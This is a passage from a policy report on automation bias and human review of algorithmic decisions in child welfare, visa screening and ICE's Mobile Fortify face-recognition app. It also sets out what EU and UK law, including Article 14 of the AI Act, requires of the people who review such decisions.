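They did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the others. Cases that should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score was displayed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

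In this comparison, a "wrong" score is one that differs from the tool's correct calculation, which might also misjudge a child's risk. However, the social workers' later findings are consistent with the correct calculation. After an investigation, they opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed scores were 11 to 15 but should have been higher, compared with 15% of the other families in that range. Nobody could make the same check for families that workers had screened out.

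De-Arteaga and colleagues think these results occurred mainly because workers had other information. They heard the call and could open the county's records, which still showed the correct history. They had also learned the job before the score existed. The tool showed no reasons for its score. If it had, workers might have noticed the fault, or they might have been persuaded not to look at the records themselves.

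The study could not separate these causes, and it doesn't show that workers knew a score was wrong. A worker who heard a frightening account of neglect may have sent someone to investigate without thinking much about the score. In that case, the family still got the right decision, but because the worker had evidence that the fault had not affected, rather than because the worker was good at spotting bad scores.

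### How far the findings carry over to visas and enforcement

A visa official also has evidence that the rating may leave out. If the software rates an applicant red largely because of her nationality, the official can read her employer's letter and look at her previous trips. In that respect, the official is more like the Allegheny workers than the iBorderCtrl guard.

A visa official's usual task is harder, though, because an honest applicant with a red rating has a score that is too high, and the Allegheny child-welfare workers were much better at correcting scores that were too low. When the score was too high, the researchers found a clear effect only at the top of the scale. A child-welfare worker who ignores a low score may also protect a child, while a visa official who ignores a red rating may have to explain herself if the visitor never goes home. She has less to fear from refusing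 an honest applicant, who may simply stay away.

Visa officials also get less feedback than social workers. A social worker who visits a family can find out whether the call was justified, but a refused applicant cannot show that she would have left on time. A visa office can learn something from the visitors it admits if it records who overstays, but it learns little about the applicants it trusts least because it admits few of them.

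De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most research on people following automation too readily concerns diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, while most research on people ignoring it concerns forecasts. Visa officials do both kinds of work when they check whether a bank statement is genuine and predict whether a visitor will overstay. An official might therefore accept a fraud alert too easily and still give too little weight to a sound prediction about overstaying.

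IPIC's errors could be harder to correct than those of the Allegheny tool, where the fault affected the score but left the records intact. According to Privacy International, the Home Office has listed thousands of people with incorrect names, photographs or immigration status. If IPIC recommends action against someone because her record wrongly lists her as an overstayer, the official who opens that record will find the same mistake.

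The Home Office has also made it hard for staff to correct records in another system, Helios, a watchlist system for border checks introduced in October 2024. Officers could not amend its records themselves. ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) reports that in the first ten days staff sent 87 correction requests to a team that no longer had the power to act on them. In October 2025 the Home Office set up a temporary way to report errors. By March 2026 officers had used it to raise more than 6,500 incidents, which led to the removal of around 5,000 incorrect records. These figures suggest that officers notice errors and report them when they have a way to.

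Three experiments in the Netherlands offer some further reassurance about deference to algorithms. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) describes two with members of the public and one with 1,345 civil servants. Each compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert, and included other evidence that should have raised doubts about the advice. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the three. This agrees with the Maryland face-matching experiment, but participants may still have relied too much on both sources.

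In the second experiment, with 904 members of the public, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had relied on a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, this alertness may fade, and officials elsewhere may never have had it.

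There is some evidence that people overrule scores unevenly in real decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. In Allegheny, by contrast, they found no sign that workers' willingness to follow the tool made racial disparities worse. A visa office could look for the same problem by counting, for each nationality, how often officials grant applications rated red and refuse those rated green. If officials readily overrule red ratings for Canadians but not for Nigerians, their review adds to any bias already in the rating.

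## American immigration agents and the Mobile Fortify face-recognition app

An immigration agent on an American street has much less information than a visa official with a file, and may know only what the person she has stopped tells her. Since May 2025, agents have been able to photograph a stranger's face with a phone app called Mobile Fortify and get back a possible name and immigration status. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country, and CBP both use the app. Both agencies belong to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). By January 2026, agents had used the app more than 100,000 times, according to court filings cited by Mother Jones.

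404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People* revealed Mobile Fortify in June 2025, based on leaked emails. One email told officers to use it on people "whose identity ICE officers do not know". The app has to work out who someone is from the face alone, whereas a passport gate checks whether a traveller is the person in her passport.

### What happens when an agent scans a face

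Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* summarises a DHS privacy document from February 2025 that describes how the app works. The app sends the photograph to CBP's Traveler Verification Service, which also matches faces at airports. If the search finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints and search DHS's main biometric database. People cannot decline a scan, and DHS keeps the photographs for 15 years even if they match nothing.

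When the search finds a match, the agent sees a name, a date of birth and, for immigrants, an identification number and any deportation order, according to IBTimes UK's *ICE Facial Recognition Tech*. She also sees a photograph from the person's most recent encounter with CBP. The software searches all of CBP's pictures, so this may not be the one that produced the match. If a poor old photograph caused a false match, the newer one may make the error obvious.

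Fingerprints would expose many false face matches, but in the procedure DHS described, the agent checks them only when the face search finds nothing. A false match could therefore end the search before the agent makes this stronger check.

Even a correct match can lead to the wrong result if the record is out of date, as happened to some EU citizens at the British gates. Just Futures Law (2026), a legal group that works with immigrants, warns that some of the databases may be inaccurate. If a woman's record shows an expired visa but she has since become a citizen, an agent could not discover this by comparing the faces.

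### Why searching many records produces more errors

The contactless British gates search tens of thousands of photographs, and each one adds a chance of a false match. 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* puts the number for Mobile Fortify at 200 million, and Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the government databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images.

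In a search for someone who is not in the records, the expected number of false matches is the number of images multiplied by *p*, the chance of a false match in one comparison. The table shows the expected number when *p* is one in a million, and how small *p* would have to be to produce only one false match in every hundred such searches.

| What the software searches | Images | False matches per search if *p* is one in a million | *p* needed for one false match in 100 searches |
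|---|---|---|---|
| One passport | 1 | 0.000001 | 1 in 100 |
| A gallery of expected travellers | 30,000 | 0.03 | 1 in 3 million |
| The figure reported by 404 Media | 200 million | 200 | 1 in 20 billion |
| The figure reported by Bloomberg | 1.2 billion | 1,200 | 1 in 120 billion |

These are illustrations, not estimates of the app's performance, because one person may appear in many images, a search may cover only some of them, and the software may show only the best matches. But a search this large needs a far stricter threshold than even the contactless gates, so the software will miss more people who are in the records. Street photographs make this worse, since the light may be poor and the person may be turning away.

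A larger database also contains closer lookalikes. Passport officers in Sydney correctly judged only about half of their lists of possible matches, with a database of just over a million. An agent using a phone during an argument to check a match from hundreds of millions of images probably has a harder task.

A false match at a passport gate lets an impostor in, but on the street it could get an innocent person detained, for example by attaching a stranger's deportation order to a citizen. The Kent students were worst at rejecting a wrong "same" label, so agents may also find false matches the hardest errors to recognise.

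A failure to find a match is weak evidence of someone's status, because the records may be missing both people who crossed the border unseen and Americans who have never had a passport.

### Two accounts of the agent's role

DHS says that agents make the decision. La Nación's *El nuevo método del ICE para identificar migrantes* reported in June 2026 on a DHS document that describes the app's results as advisory. According to the document, agents must confirm the results through established procedures and additional information, and do not use them as the sole or primary basis for enforcement. This is DHS's own account of how agents should work, and it comes with no figures on what they actually do.

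It is also hard to reconcile with how DHS classifies the app. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* reports that the department's January 2026 list of AI systems labelled Mobile Fortify "high-impact". Federal rules apply that label when a system's output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. DHS may have used it out of caution, because the rules presume that police and biometric systems are high-impact. But it had removed the label from 46 other systems, mostly because it said they only supported decisions, and it kept the label on Mobile Fortify.

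Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, gave the opposing account in a statement to 404 Media that Common Dreams reproduces. He said ICE officials had told "us" that an apparent match was a "definitive" determination of a person's status, and that an officer "may ignore evidence of American citizenship", including a birth certificate, if the app indicated that the person was an alien.

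Many later sources repeat Thompson's claim without independently confirming it. Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), quotes him, and Just Futures Law uses the same words. Thompson is a well-placed witness, but he is a political opponent of the administration, and he was reporting what unnamed officials had said, not quoting a written order.

Both accounts could be accurate, because a department's written policy can require confirmation while some of its officials tell agents that a match is conclusive. DHS's AI directive is also weaker than the statement La Nación quoted, because it forbids agents to rely *solely* on AI for arrests. An agent who combined a match with a person's accent would arguably satisfy that rule, although an accent can't confirm that the software found the right person.

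### When a match outranks a birth certificate

A letter from a coalition of campaign groups, published by the privacy organisation EPIC (2025), says that CBP does not treat a face match at the border as definitive proof of identity. If there is a problem with a match, officers check federal identity documents. If Thompson's account is right, ICE uses CBP's own matching service but ranks the match above such documents.

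One argument for preferring the match to a birth certificate is that the certificate has no photograph, so someone could carry a relative's, and a forged one may be hard to spot on the street. If matches were almost always right and false papers were common, an agent who trusted the papers would release many people she should have held.

Suppose agents scan 10,000 people and the app wrongly links 20 citizens to deportation orders, 15 of whom can show a genuine birth certificate. The app also correctly identifies ten people with deportation orders who are carrying someone else's birth certificate.

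| What the agent does when they conflict | Citizens released, of 20 | People with deportation orders released, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the match | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the birth certificate | 15 | 10 |
| Takes fingerprints or checks another record | Up to 20 | As few as 0 |

The numbers are invented, but the first row would be the same with any other numbers. An agent who must follow the app's match cannot correct a false one, even when she can see that it is wrong, so her presence does not make the decisions more accurate.

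Thompson said that officers "may" ignore documents, not that they must. An agent could still check a birth certificate and let its holder go, but one in a hurry would have an excuse not to, and the citizen could not cite a rule requiring the check.

### Three encounters

Jesus Gutiérrez, a 23-year-old American citizen, was walking home from a gym in Chicago when agents stopped him. He was not carrying an identity card and was searching his phone for a digital copy when they handcuffed him and put him in their car. They then photographed his face. Gutiérrez told the news organisation Reveal, as relayed by IBTimes UK, that the agents said he was telling the truth and "does got papers". They let him go after driving him around for about an hour.

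In this case the scan corrected the agents, who had not believed Gutiérrez, a citizen. The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology* reports officials as saying, more broadly, that the app has led to fewer detentions of people with legal status. Gutiérrez's release shows that this can happen, but it also shows how much he depended on the scan, since agents had already handcuffed him when they took the photograph. Someone the app failed to identify, or misidentified, might have stayed in the car much longer.

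Abdikafi Abdurahman Abdullahi, a Somali American who became a citizen in 2016, was waiting for a fare at Minneapolis airport in January 2026 when about a dozen agents surrounded his car. He refused to show identification and filmed them. His video shows an officer scanning his face. Abdullahi told Mother Jones that the app identified him as someone named "Ali". The agents tried to scan him again, could not identify him and walked away. DHS declined to answer questions about the incident.

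If his account is right, the agents did not treat the first match as definitive. They may have recognised the error, or they may have left because he was arguing, a crowd was filming and the second scan had not helped. A second scan is useful when a better photograph produces a different result, but it is not an independent check, because the same software searches the same records and may find the same lookalike twice.

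The best-documented error comes from a raid on farmworkers in Woodburn, Oregon, on 30 October 2025. Officers smashed a van's window, pulled out a woman on her way to work and scanned her face, according to IBTimes UK. 404 Media obtained testimony from a CBP official that the app returned two different names for her, both wrong (*ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*). Truthout's *Newly Released Footage Highlights ICE’s Use of Facial Recognition Technology* describes what appears to be the same scan. The agent testified that she had found a "very similar person" named Maria but was unsure whether this was the woman from the van, who was in fact someone else.

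This agent rightly doubted the match, but officers had detained the woman before the scan and kept her in custody afterward. Rejecting a match frees someone only if the detention depends on that match. This detention depended on an earlier decision about whom to stop, which the scan could not correct.

The courts reviewed that decision. *Five farmworkers released after Woodburn ICE detentions deemed unlawful* (Bartholomew, 2025) reports that lawyers reached only five of the more than 30 people arrested, and that all five went free. In February 2026 a judge ruled the arrests unlawful and, according to Truthout, barred agents in Oregon from making arrests without warrants. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that he found officers had targeted the area because many farmworkers lived there.

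These three cases cannot show how often the app or the agents go wrong, because people are more likely to hear about a stop if it ends in a lawsuit or a viral video. They do show that agents sometimes reject or doubt a match, which is evidence that not every agent treats a match as final.

### Lawsuits, bills and changing rules

Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet* reports that Illinois and Chicago sued in January 2026, arguing that DHS had exceeded its legal authority and abandoned safeguards that applied at the border, such as a citizen's right to prove identity with documents instead of a face scan. The ACLU has brought a class action, *Hussen v. Noem*, alleging that agents chose whom to stop and scan based on perceived race and ethnicity. Both cases are mainly about whether agents may stop and scan people at all. If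 the plaintiffs win, that could prevent many false matches, but it would not necessarily change how agents respond to the ones that still occur.

In Congress, Thompson has proposed a bill that would limit the app to ports of entry, stop DHS from sharing such apps with other police forces, and require DHS to destroy citizens' images within 12 hours (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Realigning Mobile Phone Biometrics for American Privacy Protection Act*). Senator Ed Markey and other Democrats announced a second bill, the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, in February 2026. In a November 2025 letter, Markey and other senators had already demanded that ICE stop using the app (Senator Markey's office, 2025).

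ICE has planned to extend face scanning to local police. Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reports that more than a thousand agencies could get access. Mobile Identify, an earlier CBP app for local police that CBP had withdrawn by the end of 2025, showed officers only an instruction either to contact ICE or to let the person go. This gave them even less to check than an agent who sees a name and a photograph.

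DHS took its face-recognition policy off its website in 2025. According to Biometric Update's *DHS surveillance spending tops $2.9B as domestic enforcement architecture expands*, this does not prove the department cancelled the policy, but the public can no longer tell which rules on human review apply.

In September 2026 DHS revised its general AI directive. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the new version still forbids arrests based solely on AI and requires human oversight of high-impact systems. But the department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement, including the prohibitions, if the waiver is consistent with the law and government-wide policy. The officer must document the reasons. In FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that waivers don't require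 independent review, an expiration date or public disclosure.

### The missing error rates

In January 2026, ICE had not finished its impact assessment of Mobile Fortify and had no system for monitoring harm, no adequate fail-safe and no way for people to appeal against a result. Federal rules required agencies to fix such gaps by 3 April or stop using the system. By the time DHS updated its AI inventory in July, it had generally filled in the entries for high-impact systems, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*.

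EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the January inventory contained the required information but little about how well enforcement tools perform. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have not met even the administration's own minimal transparency standards.

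DHS has not disclosed the app's error rate. If one scan in a thousand named the wrong person, the first 100,000 scans would have misidentified 100 people. An average error rate could also hide a higher rate for people with darker skin. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) reports that facial recognition has historically been less accurate for them.

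The public also has no figures on how often agents reject a match, how often they are right to do so, or how often a scan leads them to release someone they had wrongly stopped. Without these figures, nobody can test the officials' claim that the app protects people with legal status. ProPublica's *More Than 500 U.S. Citizens Have Been Detained* counted 506 citizens held by immigration agents. In more than a hundred of these cases, agents had questioned the person's citizenship. DHS denies that it arrests citizens by mistake. ProPublica's total covers detentions of every kind, so it does not measure the app's error rate.

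ICE could begin with people it has already detained, comparing each face match with the person's fingerprints and recording whether the agent accepted the match. This would reveal false matches among detainees, but not among people whom agents released because the app wrongly matched them to someone with legal status.

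## What European and British law requires of the human reviewer

The American department behind Mobile Fortify can waive its own rules on human oversight. In the European Union and Britain, legislation covers many automated decisions, and whether a decision is lawful can depend on what a person did before it took effect.

### Decisions based "solely" on automation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Its Article 22, which Green quotes, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such a decision if the person explicitly consents, a contract requires it, or a law authorises it and includes safeguards. A border agency would usually need such a law.

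Article 22 protects the person the decision concerns. Like a complaints procedure, it therefore does little about false acceptances. Chatham House reports that Canadian and Australian immigration authorities have explored automating only neutral or positive decisions, because nobody has a reason to seek review of them.

The word "solely" also leaves a loophole. Green points out that an agency could avoid the rule by having an official sign whatever the computer recommends. Regulators have tried to prevent this, and Britain's ICO has said that a decision still counts as automated if a human merely rubber-stamps it.

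The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have done so. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the ruling applies even if the person making the final decision has real power to decide differently.

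The case was about credit, but the same reasoning could apply to a visa rating or a deceit score if officials nearly always refuse people who get a bad one. That reasoning would be much harder to apply to the EU's screening of air passengers, where officers discard four out of five hits. An agency therefore needs records of how often its officials depart from a score and why.

Counting how often an officer disagrees with the software is not enough to show whether her review is effective. Green reports that European data protection authorities and the ICO have warned that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the software too often. That warning is sensible for a crude visa score, but an accurate face-matching system gives officers few errors to correct. Suppose 100 of 10,000 results are wrong. An officer who overrules 500 results looks independent, but at least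 400 of her reversals are mistakes. An officer who corrects 20 errors and reverses ten correct results reduces the number of errors to 90, yet her decisions might be treated as solely automated because she disagrees with the system only 0.3% of the time.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate a person or predict their behaviour. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

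The Act also loosened the general rule. Organisations may make most significant decisions automatically if they inform the person and let her give her side, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, including biometric data that identifies someone, so a fully automated refusal based on a face match is subject to stricter rules than one based on a bank balance.

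For many decisions, then, the second check may come only afterwards, and only if the person affected asks for it, which is a weakness of any complaints procedure.

The test also concerns how involved the official was, whether or not the decision was right. An official who reads a whole file carefully has been meaningfully involved even if they reach the wrong conclusion. Accepting a correct IPIC recommendation at a glance, to avoid writing an explanation, may not count as meaningful involvement.

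### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more specific about what a reviewer must be able to do. For AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five things the provider must enable reviewers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

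| What the reviewer must be able to do | A difficulty at the border |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Agencies often do not know or disclose its error rate in real use |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Telling people to verify an aid's advice did not help in Skitka's experiment |
| Interpret the output correctly | The readable version of iBorderCtrl's lie detector had 1,072 rules |
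| Disregard, override or reverse the output | People often overrule accurate face-matching systems when they are right |
| Interrupt or stop the system | Closing passport gates lengthens queues |

These duties are meant to make good review possible, but they don't set a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch or a limit on how many correct results she may overturn. Article 26 also requires the deployer, which at a border is the agency using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

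### Which border systems the duties cover

An agency cannot avoid the high-risk class just by having an official make the final decision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a system's intended purpose determines its class. A lie detector at a border is high-risk even if an official decides, because its output may strongly influence her through automation bias. The Commission thus treats the weakness of human review as a reason to regulate the system, while the AI Act relies on human review as one of the protections, alongside requirements for accuracy, documentation and record-keeping.

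The table shows how the draft guidelines, together with the Commission's published examples, seem to apply to different systems. The final version could differ.

| System | High-risk? | Must two people confirm a match? |
|---|---|---|
| Passport gate that compares a traveller with her own passport | Probably not | No |
| Gate that searches a gallery of stored faces | Yes | Probably not, because the traveller steps up to the camera |
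| Cameras that identify people who take no active part | Yes | Yes, unless the border exception applies |
| Lie detector | Yes | No |
| AI risk score for a traveller or visa applicant | Yes | No |

The passport gate, the system travellers meet most often, seems to fall outside Article 14 because it performs one-to-one verification. The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, distinguishes remote biometric identification from systems that only confirm that a person is who he claims to be. The examples in the European Commission's *Biometrics* make the same distinction, excluding a roadside check in which an officer compares a driver's fingerprint only with the one stored on his identity card.

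There is good reason to treat a gate check and a search differently, since a search through many faces is much more likely to produce a false match. But the distinction is less relevant to the officer's task. She may find it just as hard to reject a false match from a gate as one from a search, and a genuine traveller can be held up by either.

### Two people and the border exception

For remote biometric identification, Article 14 forbids the deployer from acting on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. In the Maryland experiment, volunteers confirmed 25% of false matches and 72% of true ones when the pairs were marked "same". If two people judged independently at those rates and both had to agree, they would confirm very roughly 6% of false matches (0.25 × 0.25) and 52% of true ones (0.72 × 0.72).

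The rule would therefore protect many innocent people, but it would also lose some correct matches. The real effect would probably be smaller, because people tend to struggle with the same faces. It would be smaller still if the second person saw the first one's answer, which is why the word "separately" matters.

Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt from the two-person rule only where EU or national law deems it disproportionate. A government might argue that a small crossing has only one officer on duty at night, or that finding a second one would hold up a long queue.

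The Commission's draft guidelines class the identification of people at borders as high-risk partly because a result can lead at once to detention or refusal of entry, with little time or opportunity to contest it. These are also good reasons to want a second opinion before acting on a match, so they weigh against the exception. If a government uses the exception, the officer still has the powers that Article 14 gives every reviewer, but no second person has to confirm the match.

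### A delay until December 2027

The high-risk duties do not yet apply to border systems. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. Pinsent Masons explains that the proposal set the latest dates on which the rules could start, and they could have started earlier if technical standards and guidance were ready. The legislation that Parliament and the member states adopted in July 2026 sets fixed dates instead.

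Under the amended Act, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the high-risk list, including those for migration, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late standards and late preparations by national authorities.

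The same regulation weakened organisations' general duty to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough. They now only have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding. The separate duty to assign oversight of high-risk systems to competent, trained people remains, but like Article 14, it does not apply until the new dates.

### Who is responsible for automation bias

Article 14 of the EU AI Act appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, according to Laux and Ruschemeier. They find it awkward that the provider must enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias when it controls only some of the causes, such as the screen design and the instructions. The agency controls workload, shifts, training and whether anyone checks the reviewer's decisions.

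A company might supply a gallery-search system with a clear warning about automation bias, and the border agency might then have each officer review matches for three hours without a break. If an officer accepts a false match, the company and the agency can each blame the other. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the agency's duty to use competent and supported reviewers should include dealing with automation bias. They consider this a plausible reading of the Act, though it is not explicit in the text.

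They also doubt that a provider can meet the duty just by adding a warning to the manual. The Act requires *effective* oversight, so they think the measures should reduce the bias.

The Act does not mention the opposite mistake of overruling a system that is right. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that this may reflect a choice to tolerate human errors more readily than errors that shift decisions to a machine. The omission could also encourage providers to design systems that push reviewers towards overruling. Such a design could easily make face-matching results worse, because people already overturn many correct answers.

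### How an agency could show that oversight works

Proving a breach would be difficult. An officer who accepts one false match may have deferred to the software, or she may have thought the faces looked alike. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that showing bias usually requires evidence from many decisions, and that recreating a reviewer's working conditions in a later experiment would often cost too much. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training materials or use time stamps to see whether reviewers had paid attention. An officer who confirmed 200 matches at two seconds each would have trouble showing that she had looked properly. Sometimes nobody knows whether a decision was wrong, as when a visa is refused and the applicant might have gone home on time.

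*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the officer has an override button and has attended a course. An experiment could put known errors among the officer's cases and count how many she corrects and how many correct results she overturns.

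A few hundred cases could be enough for such an experiment. In the earlier example, where one result in a hundred was wrong, reviewers had to overturn fewer than about 0.8% of the correct results. With 100 known errors, the agency could measure an 80% correction rate to within about eight percentage points. If the reviewers overturned none of 375 correct results, the agency could be about 95% confident that the true rate at which they overturn correct results was below 0.8%.

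But those numbers would make errors far more common than they are at work, and people catch more of them when they are common. At a realistic error rate of one in a hundred, the 100 errors would be spread over 10,000 results, which a large agency could divide among its officers over several weeks. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that empirical testing could be the gold standard, but doubt that EU lawmakers and standards bodies would impose the expense on every high-risk system. They propose that the technical standards at least refer to the latest research on automation bias, so that providers have to keep up with it.

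### Green's objection and his alternative

Green thinks that laws of this kind require people to do something they can't. Twenty of the policy documents in his survey restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion and the rest call for meaningful oversight. He argues that none of the three approaches reliably protects people. Agencies adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then expect the same staff to recognise its mistakes. Police officers in London, for example, judged a live face-recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they actually were. Explanations of an algorithm's output may not help, since in some studies they increased trust in wrong advice.

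Green's second argument is that human oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable. Austria's employment service praised an algorithm for its objectivity and precision, but when critics objected, it described the algorithm as only a second opinion. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing if they used their own discretion, and upheld one man's sentence because the lower court would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that if a score is not allowed to change any decisions, there is no reason to use it.

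The first argument is too broad. Officers at the referral desk correct many of the passport gates' errors, and the workers in Allegheny County declined to follow many faulty scores. The second argument holds despite these exceptions. A reviewer who catches a third of the errors still misses two-thirds, and because she is there, a government may buy a system it would otherwise have rejected.

Green wants agencies to justify a system in writing before they use it. They would first ask whether the system would be unacceptable even with safeguards. If not, they would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is, given what is at stake. Green does not propose removing people and letting software decide.

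This approach would give different answers for different border systems. Matching a face to a passport needs little discretion, so a well-tested gate could make most decisions while a person supervises. Judging whether a visitor's story is true needs a lot of discretion, and there was little evidence that iBorderCtrl was accurate, so people should decide without it. A trustworthy visa score might assist an official, but only if research showed that it improved the official's decisions.

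The agency would then have to test whether people can provide the oversight it has planned. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then testing the officials who would use the system. If people could not provide that oversight, the agency would not introduce the system in that form. Once the system was in use, the agency would keep monitoring overrides, including for racial disparities.

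Finally, the agency would publish its justification, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments need the council's approval before using surveillance technology. Such a requirement would be harder to apply at borders, where agencies say publicity helps smugglers and impostors. A legislature could still examine override tests and error rates without seeing every rule or threshold. Approval doesn't make a system accurate, and voters may tolerate errors that fall mainly on foreigners.

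### Reviewers and discriminatory advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, has run an experiment of the kind Green recommends. In the experiment, described in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from AI. Some received advice from a system designed to be fair, and others from a generic system that discriminated.

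The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Those who had the fair system made less gender-biased choices, although their own prejudices still affected them. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that the professionals needed guidance on when to override the system's advice.

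The result is hard to dismiss because the participants were professionals and there were many of them. However, hiring and lending are not border control, and a border officer might be more alert to discrimination, as the Dutch civil servants seemed to be after the childcare benefits scandal. Still, the result suggests that a government worried about a biased visa score should correct the score first and not count on officials to compensate for it.

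Discrimination often can't be seen in a single case. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system that selects four of ten men and three of ten women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% that the system's provider had set as the minimum for fairness. A reviewer who looked at the seven rejected women one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of the decisions.

### Accountability, reasons and appeal

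Defenders of these laws can reply that human review has purposes other than accuracy. Chatham House notes that policymakers want a person or institution to remain accountable and liable for the outcome. Forti connects this to two rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The right to good administration obliges authorities to give reasons for their decisions, and the right to an effective remedy lets people challenge them. A traveller has a fair complaint if no one has to explain why they were sent home, even if the refusal was correct.

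This is a strong argument for having an official answer for a refusal, even if she corrects few errors. But she can give the traveller a reason only if she knows it. If a program reports only a score of 48, she can repeat the number but can't explain it. The AI Act gives people affected by many high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision, though EU or national law can limit this right.

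Accountability can also fall on the wrong person. Green recounts that after Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false face match, the software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have done better, but they had not chosen the system. Chatham House cites research finding that American immigration detention officials had altered a risk tool until it could no longer recommend release. An officer can be held responsible for accepting the tool's recommendation, but responsibility for removing the option of release should lie with the people who altered the tool.

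Appeals correct only some of the errors that reviewers miss. Forti points out that the Commission accepts a 1% rate of missed identifications for the EU's Entry/Exit System, a database of foreign travellers' crossings, and that this could affect 1,000 people in 100,000 searches. If officers wrongly refused all 1,000, one in 20 of those travellers appealed, and every appeal succeeded, appeals would correct 50 errors and leave 950. A successful appeal may also come too late, for example for someone travelling to a wedding.

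A traveller may be unable to sue anyone. Forti explains that people can ask the EU courts to annul legally binding acts, but that much of Frontex's work at the border involves none. To claim damages, a traveller would have to show who caused the harm, which the shared databases make difficult.

Reasons can still help to correct errors, but mainly because the traveller can spot the mistake. If an officer says that the record shows an overstay in 2023, the traveller can produce the stamp that proves she left on time. This works for an outdated record or a mistaken name, where the traveller knows a fact that the agency does not. It works less well for a deceit score, because she has no document to prove that she was telling the truth, and it does not help when the gate has accepted an impostor.
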